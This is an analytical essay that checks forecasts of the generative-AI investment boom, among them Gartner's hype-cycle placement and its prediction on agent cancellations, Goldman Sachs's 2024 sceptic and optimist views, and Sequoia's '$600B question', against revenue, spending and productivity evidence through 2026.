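Gartner's 2025 chart, which put generative AI in the trough, also conflicts with its earlier forecast that over 80% of enterprises would have used the technology by 2026, four times the share at which Gartner's plateau begins. The two can be reconciled because "used" is much weaker than "adopted". But then the 80% forecast is a poor guide to adoption, and clients were likely to read it as a forecast of adoption.

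The placement fairly reflected the mood of many corporate buyers, but it was a poor guide to what to do next. One reason is that the curve implies technologies recover from the trough, and by The Economist's count most never do.

### Goldman Sachs's sceptics and optimists

In June 2024 Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: too much spend, too little benefit?* (Nathan and Grimberg, 2024). Technology companies, utilities and others were set to spend around $1 trillion in the coming years on data centres, chips and the power grid. The spending had so far produced little benefit beyond reports of programmers working faster.

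Jim Covello, the bank's head of global equity research, argued against the spending. He said AI would have to solve a trillion-dollar problem to earn a decent return on a trillion dollars, and replacing low-paid work with very expensive machines seemed an unlikely way to do it. He called the usual reply, that new technology starts out expensive and becomes cheap, "revisionist history", because Amazon could undercut bookshops from its first day by not having shops. He said computer chips got cheaper only because Intel had competitors, and nobody could match Nvidia. His team had found that AI updated the figures in the team's company models faster than people did, but at six times the cost. He also argued that if AI did save a company money, its rivals could buy the same software, and competition would pass the savings on to customers.

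He also said that even basic summaries often came out "illegible and nonsensical", and he doubted that models would ever reason well enough to replace people in complex work.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, was more measured in his scepticism. He estimated that about 20% of the tasks in the economy were exposed to AI and that only 23% of those would be worth automating within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Two experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of the labour cost of a task. Because labour is only part of total cost, he calculated a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over the decade. He lowered this to 0.53% because some tasks are harder for AI to learn, and estimated that GDP would end up about 0.9% higher.

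Joseph Briggs, an economist at Goldman, used much the same method and estimated a productivity gain of about 9% and a GDP gain of 6.1%. He assumed that AI would eventually automate 25% of tasks, and he counted the new jobs and products that displaced workers would move into, which Acemoglu left out. Briggs calculated that these two choices explain more than 80% of the gap between his estimates and Acemoglu's. Acemoglu's 23% is probably the weakest number in either calculation, because it comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost of installing cameras to inspect bread has no obvious bearing on the cost of using a language model to draft a letter.

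The ten years run to 2034, so neither forecast has failed yet. Briggs himself expected adoption to stay too low for large gains in the first few years, so the absence of a visible boom in 2026 is consistent with both forecasts.

Covello's claims about AI's abilities soon proved wrong. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, less than three months after the interview. Lichtenberg reports that by June 2026 Covello had conceded that the technology had advanced rapidly and that consumer adoption had been "magnificent". Covello had also guessed that investors might begin to lose enthusiasm if important uses didn't become clearer within 12 to 18 months, which meant by December 2025 at the latest. The uses did become clearer, above all in programming.

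Two of the bank's analysts, Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan, were optimistic. Rangan argued that in every computing cycle, infrastructure comes first and the "killer application" last. Sheridan said he would become more worried if no consumer application reached a large scale within 6 to 18 months, a test that ChatGPT easily passed. He also thought that investors were demanding evidence of returns and would punish companies that couldn't supply any. Covello likewise expected weak share prices to force the big cloud companies to be more careful, but they increased their spending.

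Covello's investment advice held up better than his argument. Because bubbles can take years to burst, he told clients to keep their shares in the companies that supplied the boom, with chip makers first, then utilities, then cloud companies. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose from $115 billion in fiscal 2025 to $194 billion in fiscal 2026. A client who agreed with Covello about AI and sold all these shares would have done much worse than one who followed his advice.

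Neither side anticipated how much companies would spend. The trillion dollars was supposed to cover several years, but Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta alone will probably spend more than that in 2025 and 2026 combined. Lichtenberg quotes George Lee, co-head of the Goldman Sachs Global Institute, as expecting spending to eventually reach $7 trillion to $8 trillion. The bank's estimates have clearly risen, but they cover different periods, so the increase isn't strictly sevenfold in two years.

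### The $600 billion question

David Cahn of the venture firm Sequoia Capital raised a similar worry the same month in *AI's $600B Question*. He started with the yearly rate at which Nvidia should be selling chips by the end of the year, which his total implies was about $150 billion. He doubled that to $300 billion because chips are roughly half the cost of a data centre, with buildings, energy and backup generators making up the rest. He then doubled it again to give the companies that rent out the computing a gross margin of 50%. Their customers would therefore have to pay $600 billion for that year's investment to make sense.

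Cahn then compared this with what the industry might earn. He generously assumed new AI revenue of $10 billion a year each for Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta, and $5 billion each for six other companies, a total of $70 billion. Even with a few more companies added, the gap was about $500 billion.

The two figures in that subtraction cover different periods. The $70 billion is a single year's revenue, but the $600 billion is what the chips and buildings paid for in one year must earn over their whole life, as Cahn explained two years later in *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). If the equipment lasts four years, the 2024 investment needed about $150 billion a year, and the shortfall was nearer $80 billion.

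But companies kept investing, and each year's spending requires additional revenue. The table compares Cahn's estimates with the revenue of the leading AI labs. The dates match only roughly, and the revenue in the 2025 row is from about six months after the estimate, which makes it look better by comparison.

| Cahn's estimate | Revenue required | Leading labs' yearly revenue rate | Requirement as a multiple of revenue |
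|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $200 billion | $2 billion (OpenAI, December 2023) | 100 |
| June 2024 | $600 billion | $3.4 billion (OpenAI) | 176 |
| June 2025 | $840 billion | $30 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic, start of 2026) | 28 |
| July 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $100 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | 15 |

Since June 2024, the gap has more than doubled in dollars but has shrunk by more than 90% as a multiple. Which change matters more depends on whether revenue keeps growing at close to its recent rate, and the table doesn't show whether it will.

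Cahn's four estimates add up to about $3.1 trillion, or nearly $800 billion a year if everything lasts four years. The two labs take in far less than that, but they aren't the whole industry. Cloud companies rent AI computing to other customers, and Meta uses AI chips to choose which advertisements to show, which produces revenue that isn't labeled as AI. However, much of the cloud companies' AI income comes from the labs, so adding it to the labs' revenue would count some money twice.

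Cahn was wrong about parts of the chip market. In June 2024 he thought that the shortage had mostly ended, that buyers were stockpiling, and that Nvidia's next chip would bring a "final surge" in demand. He also expected the price of renting computing power to fall towards its running cost, as air fares do. In 2026, 董's Chinese-language article *顶尖风投a16z：顶尖人才涌向AI基建，基础设施设计将“推倒重来”* quoted partners at Andreessen Horowitz as saying that nearly every chip was sold before it was made, that rental prices had fallen and then recovered, and that orders for key components ran to 2028. The partners were launching a fund to invest in AI infrastructure, which gave them a strong reason to stress scarcity, but Cahn also wrote in his own update that spending had sped up again.

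That update also fits poorly with his earlier forecast. Cahn's *AI in 2026*, written the previous December, predicted a "Year of Delays" for data centres and faster adoption by users. Many sites may well be late, but by July he was describing a "material re-acceleration" in capital spending.

Unlike Covello, Cahn never doubted the technology. He wrote in 2024 that AI would create huge economic value and that, if he was right, the damage would fall mainly on investors. By July 2026 he was telling readers to "stand in awe" of Anthropic's growth, and thought that AI coding offered a clearer way to pay for the data centres than anything he had seen in 2023. Sequoia had by then published famous essays making both the optimistic and the sceptical case, so at least one was likely to prove partly right.

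### Returns and productivity

The sceptics' strongest remaining argument is about financial returns. Lichtenberg reports that in June 2026 Covello thought AI investment had moved further from making money over the previous two years, and that in many ways companies were losing more on the technology than before. Lee, the optimist in the same discussion, agreed that taking business from other companies wouldn't be enough to repay trillions of dollars, and that AI would have to create new economic activity.

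Gartner (2026) calculated in October that owners of AI data centres would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending, their financing costs and a 12% return. If they keep spending at their current pace, more than $3.5 trillion of that spending could be exposed to impairment, meaning a write-down of assets that are worth less than their owners paid. Because Gartner says only that the money "could be exposed", without predicting a loss, this forecast will be about as hard to check as its older ones.

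Chip makers have gained the most from the money spent so far. According to 赵 in *知名PE合伙人斯坦福授课* (in Chinese), Apoorv Agrawal of the investment firm Altimeter told a Stanford class that chip makers received about 75% of the roughly $300 billion in revenue that the AI industry had added over two years. He put gross margins at about 75% for companies like Nvidia and between 0% and 30% for AI applications, and estimated that 95% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing. These are one investor's estimates, but they fit Covello's point that a supplier without serious rivals can keep its prices high. They also suggest that the 50% margin in Cahn's formula is closer to what investors need than to what they are getting.

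Evidence of higher productivity is still weak outside the technology sector. Crawford Del Prete, a former president of IDC, told Vellante in October 2026 that he saw early signs of gains but that "we're not yet seeing them in the numbers". The economist Jason Furman called the signs "debatable and not large" in "The AI Boom's Two Engines" (November 2026), and estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. That figure measures spending on the technology, not the benefits of using it.

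Cognizant, an IT services company, is one of the few firms to have checked its own 2023 forecast. It told a Fortune conference in June 2026 that AI was already disrupting 93% of jobs, six years sooner than it had projected, but that the productivity gains it had expected to follow had not yet appeared.

None of this shows that returns won't come. Vellante notes that productivity also lagged behind spending in the personal computer and internet eras, and Covello himself says that a delay doesn't mean they will never come. But Covello also asks how long people can keep saying it is early, which seems a fair question for the optimists, who rarely say when they expect returns.

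Investors remain patient. Lichtenberg noted in June that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was profitable, but when Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, it was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever" (Associated Press, November 2026).

### Cancelled agents

Gartner's best-known unresolved forecast, made in June 2025, is that companies will cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear business value. According to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025), Gartner reasoned that most projects were early experiments and that many vendors were "agent washing", or relabelling ordinary chatbots and assistants as agents. Gartner thought only about 130 of the thousands of companies that claimed to sell agents really did.

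The case for the forecast is reasonable. Covello, who thinks some of today's agents are "terrific", says companies are putting them on top of data that isn't ready. Lichtenberg also quotes a Cisco executive who found that trust within the teams using AI most intensively began to drop after about nine months.

However, models have improved a great deal since June 2025, so a project that failed with last year's model might work with this year's. That could equally lead companies to keep their projects going or to scrap an old agent and start again with a better one, which would count as a cancellation even though the company was using more AI than before.

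Agent washing makes the forecast harder to interpret too. If most of the products marketed as agents in 2025 weren't agents, companies that cancel them will have learned more about their suppliers than about agents. The same problem affects Gartner's prediction that 40% of enterprise applications will include task-specific agents by the end of this month. The prediction may well be true by vendors' own labels, but it almost certainly isn't by the standard that left only 130 real vendors.

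Scoring the cancellation forecast would require a list of agentic projects, a rule for which ones count, and a record of what happened to each. Gartner is in the best position to collect this information because its clients run the projects, and it could start any time before the end of 2027.
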